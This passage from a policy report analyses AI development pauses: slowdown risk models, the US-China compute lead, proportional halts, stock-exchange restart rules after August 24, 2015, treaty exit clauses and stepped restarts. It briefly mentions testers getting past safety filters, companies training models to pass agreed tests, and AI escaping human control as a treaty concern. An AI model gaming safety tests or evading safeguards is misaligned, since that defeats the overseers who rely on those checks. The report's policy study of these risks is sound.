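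The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts, perhaps because an AI still under control helps align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, one of Gan's rules with the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The baseline results therefore offer little reassurance to people who expect superintelligence to be the main danger.

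Whether the chips for extra safety research should come from customers or capabilities research depends on less dramatic assumptions. In the baseline, taking them from customers does less harm if customers could use the chips that capabilities research frees up when it ends, because delaying that end would deprive them of a lot of service. The answer changes if capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of the computing power, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those figures, the chips should come from slowing capabilities research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

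*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models only one company. In place of rivals, it sets a deadline under which no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan bases this limit on an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders halted. The model can't test that estimate or predict how a rival would respond to a slowdown.

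### Whether a slowdown hands the lead to China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has room to slow down, by which he means running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He thinks the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the US research lead of a few months matters less. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the computing ratio at ten to one.

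The ratio between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could therefore use some of that advantage for safety and security and still keep up.

Dean and Larsen's example of a compute cap leaves an American company with about 30 percent of its former research computing. If the company started with 3.5 times as much as a Chinese company that still gives the original 66 percent of its chips to research, the two would then have about the same amount (0.30 × 3.5 ≈ 1.05). The American company would keep its existing lead but stop extending it. If the cap allowed only 15 percent of its chips for research, it would have about 80 percent as much research computing as the Chinese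 company, and its lead would start to shrink.

More computing power also lets a country run more copies of its models. Suppose China used half of its computing power for research. If the US used the same amount for research, it would have about 17 times as much computing power left to run models as China would. Even if both countries' models were equally good, the US could run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

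Parrack also doubts that working at full speed produces the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. If spies can copy the best American model, a lead of several months can disappear at once.

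The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too. How much depends on how far Chinese companies rely on copying, for example by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries' models improve by 10 points a year and that half of China's progress comes from copying. If the US slows to 6 points, the copied part of China's progress falls from 5 points to 3, so China improves by 8 points and gains 2 a year on the US. If China copied nothing, it would gain 4. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of China's progress actually comes from copying.

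Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail:

- **China could combine its companies' chips when the US can't.** If the leading American company owned a quarter of all American computing power, it would have only 2.25 times as much as a single project using all of China's.
- **Export controls could fail while the US slows down.** Anthropic describes a future in which Chinese companies use loopholes in access to computing power to catch up. Anthropic would benefit from tighter limits on Chinese competitors, but the danger is real, because Parrack's argument depends on China staying short of chips.
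- **The US could lose its lead by accident.** Officials might not notice that China had moved ahead until it was too late to respond.

Losing the lead is the most serious of these problems, because the figure of 1.9 applies only if the two companies' models are equally capable. In Gan's baseline, better models make research up to ten times as fast with the same chips, so a rival with a good enough model could cancel the American advantage in computing power. A developer at full speed would need almost a year to gain that much capability at the start of the 18 months, but only about five weeks near the end. An American company that fell five weeks behind at that stage might do research no faster than its rival, even with more chips. This calculation combines two uncertain models, so the exact numbers matter less than how much the safe margin shrinks.

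A moderate national slowdown begun soon would not necessarily hand the lead to China. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period to set the United States back two months, which may be less than its lead and is much less than the year a rival might need to catch up. A 15 percent cap could cause a delay of about a year, which leaves little or no margin. It would be safer if China accepted a similar limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

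### Keeping the harm in proportion

A partial halt does disproportionate harm if a narrower or shorter one would reduce the danger about as much. A rule that stopped a company from serving customers with a safe older model would fail this test, because that service adds little to the danger from the next model. A rule can also fail because the risky work moves elsewhere. Suppose it stops 100 hours of risky training, but 40 of those hours move to a developer whose work is twice as dangerous. Those 40 hours carry as much risk as 80 of the original hours, so the rule removes only a fifth of the danger while causing nearly as much disruption as if no work had moved.

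Narrowing a halt helps avoid both problems. A regulator can restrict only the model or activity that caused the alarm, but a narrow rule is easier to get around. Restricting one company makes sense when its safeguards have failed in a way that others' have not. If every leading company has the same weakness, restricting one mostly moves the danger to its rivals.

Exemptions can protect customers and safety research, but they also tempt companies to relabel capabilities research as safety work. Some genuine safety research also makes models more capable. Gan tested rules that a regulator had to choose before knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about how productive the research was raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. When the research also advanced capabilities and the regulator did not know it, the probability rose by as much as 5.9 points, because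 the regulator had room for much more safety research. An auditor should therefore check how much exempt projects advance capabilities, as well as how much computing power they use.

The right duration depends on when a halt starts and who joins it. A leading company loses little by halting for a few weeks while its rivals are a year from catching up, but it could lose its lead in the same few weeks once AI does most of the research. A halt by one country at that stage would have to be very short, while a joint halt could last longer because each country's rivals would have stopped too. An early expiry date limits the harm from a false alarm, and a regulator can renew the halt if the danger remains.

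## How a pause ends

A pause with a fixed expiry date ends on schedule, whether or not the danger has passed. American stock exchanges had this problem on August 24, 2015, when many stocks and funds resumed trading after a five-minute pause and soon stopped again. The exchanges then changed their rules so that trading resumes only when an auction can match the waiting orders at an acceptable price. An AI pause also needs a restart condition, but it has to be a different one, because an auction can't show that a model is safe.

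### How an exchange restarts trading

In normal trading, an order goes through as soon as someone takes the other side. If an exchange restarted that way after a halt, the first few orders would set the price. Instead, it collects orders while trading is stopped and then holds an auction in which everyone trades at one price. It chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands, as in this example with invented orders:

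| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $47 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| $48 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $49 | 300 | 800 | 300 |

The stock reopens at $48. Buyers who offered less and sellers who wanted more do not trade.

The auction can't reopen trading until a minimum time has passed, so that traders can send orders. The auction price must also fall within a band, called a price collar, so that a few careless orders can't reopen a stock at an absurd price.

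### The repeated halts of August 24, 2015

Prices were already falling before the market opened that Monday. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, but by 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, explains why the fall did not set off the market-wide circuit breaker. The S&P 500 is calculated from prices on the exchange where each stock is listed. At 9:35 the New York exchange had opened only 38 percent of its stocks in the index, and the index still used Friday's prices for the rest. As a result, it never fell more than 5.2 percent, which was short of the 7 percent threshold.

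On August 24, 2015, 1,058 of the 1,278 single-stock pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, 90 of which were paused at least once. Of those 90, 16 were paused only once and 50 were paused more than four times, including one that was paused 11 times.

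SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy (2016) traced the extreme price moves to a surge in trading and a shortage of people willing to take the other side. The pauses contributed to the shortage. Trading firms interviewed for *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) said they had held back partly because pauses in related securities kept them from hedging their risks.

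The pauses also delayed the recovery. In *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, Nadig (2015) reports that 60 percent of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Wilson's group, writing for the New York Stock Exchange, concluded that the pauses slowed the selling but their number and speed made it harder for prices to rebound.

The reopening rules were partly at fault. A letter from BlackRock, Vanguard and other financial firms, *SEC Action to Address Market Structure Issues Related to August 24, 2015* (Small, Browne and colleagues, 2016), blamed the narrow price collars at NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most American funds. Under these collars, some securities could reopen no more than 1 percent from their last price.

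Suppose a fund is worth $95, but panic selling has pushed it down to $80 when trading pauses. With a 1 percent collar, the fund can reopen at no more than $80.80. Buying then lifts the price to the top of its 5 percent trading band at $84.84, which causes another pause. The fund reopens at no more than $85.69 and pauses again at $89.97. The fund needs two more pauses to return to a price buyers would have paid at the first reopening.

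A trader quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought that five minutes was also too short in some cases, because the underlying markets had not yet settled. The two explanations are compatible, since reopening at the right price depended on both a collar wide enough to allow that price and a pause long enough for buyers to arrive.

### How the exchanges changed their rules

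In January 2016 the SEC approved wider collars on NYSE Arca as an interim measure. A year later it approved a common procedure for all the exchanges that list stocks. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016) sets out how it works:

1. Five minutes after the pause begins, the exchange checks whether it can hold the auction. It can't if the price would fall outside the collar, or if some orders to trade at any price would go unfilled.
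2. If the check fails, the exchange extends the pause by a full five minutes and widens the collar, but only in the direction in which the price was moving.
3. If the second check also fails, the exchange extends the pause and widens the collar again. From then on, it reopens the stock as soon as the auction can succeed.

For example, if a stock's trading band runs from $95 to $105 and heavy selling causes a pause at $95, the first auction may set a price as low as $90.25. The lower limit drops to $85.50 after one extension and $80.75 after two. The upper limit stays at $105, so a sudden reversal can't push the price above the limit that applied before the pause.

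After a stock had been paused for ten minutes, exchanges other than its main one used to be able to resume trading it, even if the main exchange had not. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) requires them to wait for the main exchange unless a technical fault prevents it from reopening the stock. Trading also can't resume without new price bands.

The exchanges expected these changes to reduce repeat pauses, but little public evidence shows whether they did. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75 percent after a separate change to how exchanges choose some stocks' first reference price of the day. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the single-stock rule, counts 10,763 pauses in 2025, 22.5 percent more than in 2024.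 It does not give the number of repeats.

AI regulators could usefully copy the rule that a pause lasts a minimum time and ends only when a condition is met. But the exchanges also relax the condition as time passes, which is reasonable for a stock because a price far from the old one may be correct. If an AI safety standard became easier to meet every month, a company could get its model to pass just by waiting.

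### What treaties say about ending

Most proposals for international limits on AI cover the restrictions in much more detail than how to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty regimes.

| Agreement | How it can end, or how a member can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | After about 14 years, two years' notice from one member ends it for all | Japan gave notice |
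| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A member can leave after "extraordinary events" | North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which many members do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No end date, but a member can leave after extraordinary events | The US left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No end date; three months' notice to leave | No member has left, though some accuse others of violations |
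| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | A member can leave after four years | No member has left |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions; six months' notice to leave | The Soviet Union collapsed before the term ended, and new treaties followed |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | A member can leave after three years, with a year's notice | The US left, rejoined and gave notice again |
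| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave | No member has left, but no nuclear power has joined |

None of them specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its aim. That omission is unsurprising for a ban on biological weapons, which is meant to last forever, but it leaves the designers of a temporary AI limit with little to copy.

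Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, and later raise the cap in steps. He judges each possible condition for raising it by four tests:

- Accuracy: does the condition hold only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without reducing the danger?
- Verifiability: can everyone agree on whether it has been met?
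- Sovereignty: does it leave each country enough control that it won't be tempted to break the agreement?
- Precedent: have earlier treaties used it successfully?

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition written down | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
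| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body will write | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. The only condition that scores high on accuracy has almost no precedent, and the fixed time limit, which has the best precedent, scores low on accuracy. An absence of incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident on purpose. The absence is also weak evidence about stronger models, because it would only cover models that the agreement already allows.

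Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Since nobody can yet write an accurate condition, he recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation would propose some. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. In the ozone treaties, countries similarly agreed to study the problem first and wrote binding limits two years later, but Finke would put the AI limits in force from the start because AI advances so much faster.

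The plan is weakest if the five years pass without agreement. The members could then extend the limit by two years or let it end. A single country that wanted to resume could therefore end the limit by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. If ten countries each independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to extend, all ten would agree only 35 percent of the time. Finke mentions that a smaller group of members could decide on the conditions instead, and a similar rule for extensions would reduce the risk of one country blocking them.

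### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind a case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and begins to build a data centre. Members would want to be free to resume development before the data centre was finished. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale AI data centre takes 12 months. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent of the notice periods were shorter than four months.

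The right notice period would change with the technology. Countries could accept a longer notice period if they could track chips well enough to detect a rival's data centre before it was running. If a rival could train a competitive model on chips it already had, even four months might be too long. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations make such training more plausible. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

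### Who has to prove what

A pause can be set to expire unless someone renews it, to continue until someone proves that resuming development is safe, or to run until a checkpoint where a named body decides whether to extend it.

| Restart condition | Who carries the burden of proof | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | Whoever wants the pause to continue | Companies withhold bad results, lobby against renewal and prepare to restart on the expiry date |
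| Proof of safety | The company that wants to resume | Companies train models to pass the agreed tests, and opponents keep demanding new ones |
| Checkpoint that may extend the pause | The reviewing body, which must justify its decision | Companies save good results for the review, and a cautious reviewer can extend the pause again and again |

An expiry date is the best protection against a pause that outlives its purpose, but it is risky when the danger is poorly understood. If researchers have learned nothing by that date, they will have no strong evidence for renewing the pause, so work will resume.

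If safety must be proved before the pause ends, the same ignorance instead keeps the pause in place. A test can also give false confidence. Finke describes an experiment with filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers attacked the filters for 3,000 hours, and no tester got past them in all ten test cases. In an open challenge, several people did so within five days. A restart condition based on the first test would have let the company resume too early.

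A checkpoint prevents a lack of knowledge from deciding whether a pause ends, provided that the rule specifies what happens when the reviewers can't agree. OpenAI reviewed its own safeguards before it ended its September pause, so the company that wanted to resume also decided whether it could. An outside reviewer would be more credible, especially if it had to publish its reasons and state what evidence would change its mind.

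How a pause ends should depend on what it restricts. A mild waiting period can expire automatically, because a mistaken restart does limited harm and other safeguards remain. A halt to all frontier training could last until a review, and continue for a short, fixed time if the reviewers are divided. Requiring proof of safety before lifting a pause makes the most sense for acts that nobody can undo, such as releasing a dangerous model for download.

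### Separate thresholds for pausing and restarting

A restriction that begins and ends at the same threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a regulator measures the share of simulated attacks that get past a company's safeguards and pauses training when that share exceeds 5 percent. The table compares a rule that lifts the pause as soon as the share drops below 5 percent with one that waits until it drops below 3 percent. The monthly results are invented and, for simplicity, the same under both rules.

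| Month | Attacks that succeed | Restart below 5 percent | Restart below 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 percent | Training | Training |
| 2 | 5.2 percent | Paused | Paused |
| 3 | 4.8 percent | Training | Paused |
| 4 | 5.3 percent | Paused | Paused |
| 5 | 4.7 percent | Training | Paused |
| 6 | 3.9 percent | Training | Paused |
| 7 | 2.8 percent | Training | Training |
| 8 | 3.6 percent | Training | Training |

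The safeguards barely changed in the first five months. If testers try 1,000 attacks and the true success rate is 5 percent, the measured rate will usually fall between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. With the single threshold, training therefore stops and restarts by chance. A result below 3 percent would be very unlikely unless the safeguards had improved.

The drawback of the lower threshold is a longer pause, five months instead of two. A regulator could narrow the gap by running more tests, since with 4,000 attacks the range due to chance would be half as wide. The regulator could also require two good results in a row or set a minimum length for each stage, as Austin did with its two-week rule.

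This method works only for a quantity that can fall, such as the success rate of attacks or an estimate of monthly risk. A model's capability does not fall when a company improves its safeguards. If a pause began because a model could complete 70 percent of a set of research tasks, and could end only when that figure fell to 60, it would never end. The restart condition for such a pause has to be based on the safeguards instead.

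### The build-up during a pause

Chips and data can accumulate during a pause, along with the unused methods that Lifland calls a software overhang. A company may keep receiving chips it ordered years earlier, and its customers keep producing conversations that it can train on. When training resumes, the company can use all of these at once.

By a rough calculation, the first training run after a one-year pause could be equivalent to one with 12 times the computing power of the last run before it. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, so it would quadruple during the pause. If methods also became three times as efficient, as Scher and colleagues estimate for a typical year, the combined increase would be 4 × 3 = 12 times. Without a pause, developers would probably have spread that increase over several models and could have learned from each one.

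The evidence that AI companies would catch up this way comes mostly from models. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay is based on the same idea of catching up, but the 2026 pauses were too short and narrow to test it. Nuclear testing did surge after a pause. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months, including the largest ever. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, as AI researchers could if a pause stopped only large training runs.

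The jump would be smaller if the pause also capped research computing, or if investors left, as Leicht expects, and companies cancelled their chip orders.

### Returning in steps

A regulator can limit the jump by raising the permitted size of a training run gradually. It has to allow for better methods when it does so. In the example above, simply restoring the old limit on computing power would permit a model equivalent to three times the old one, because methods have become three times as efficient. A gradual return might look like this:

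| Step | Equivalent size of the new run, compared with the last one before the pause | Actual computing power allowed, compared with that run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.67 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 12 times | 4 times |

Evaluators would test the model from each step before the next step began. If training and testing took two months per step, the return would take eight months. Methods would keep improving during that time, so the regulator would have to recalculate the limits at each step. The regulator should raise its limit only when a model passes, unlike the exchanges, which widen their collars in steps when an auction fails.

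Biologists have restarted dangerous research in a similar way. In 1974, leading scientists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits.

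Companies would still have a reason to start their largest permitted runs on the same day, which could give evaluators more models than they could test properly. The New York exchange had a similar bottleneck on August 24, when it needed more than 15 minutes to open all its stocks. A regulator could give companies different restart dates, or allow each new run only when an evaluation team was free to test the resulting model. Staggered dates would favour whichever company went first, so the regulator would need a neutral way to set the order, such as a lottery.
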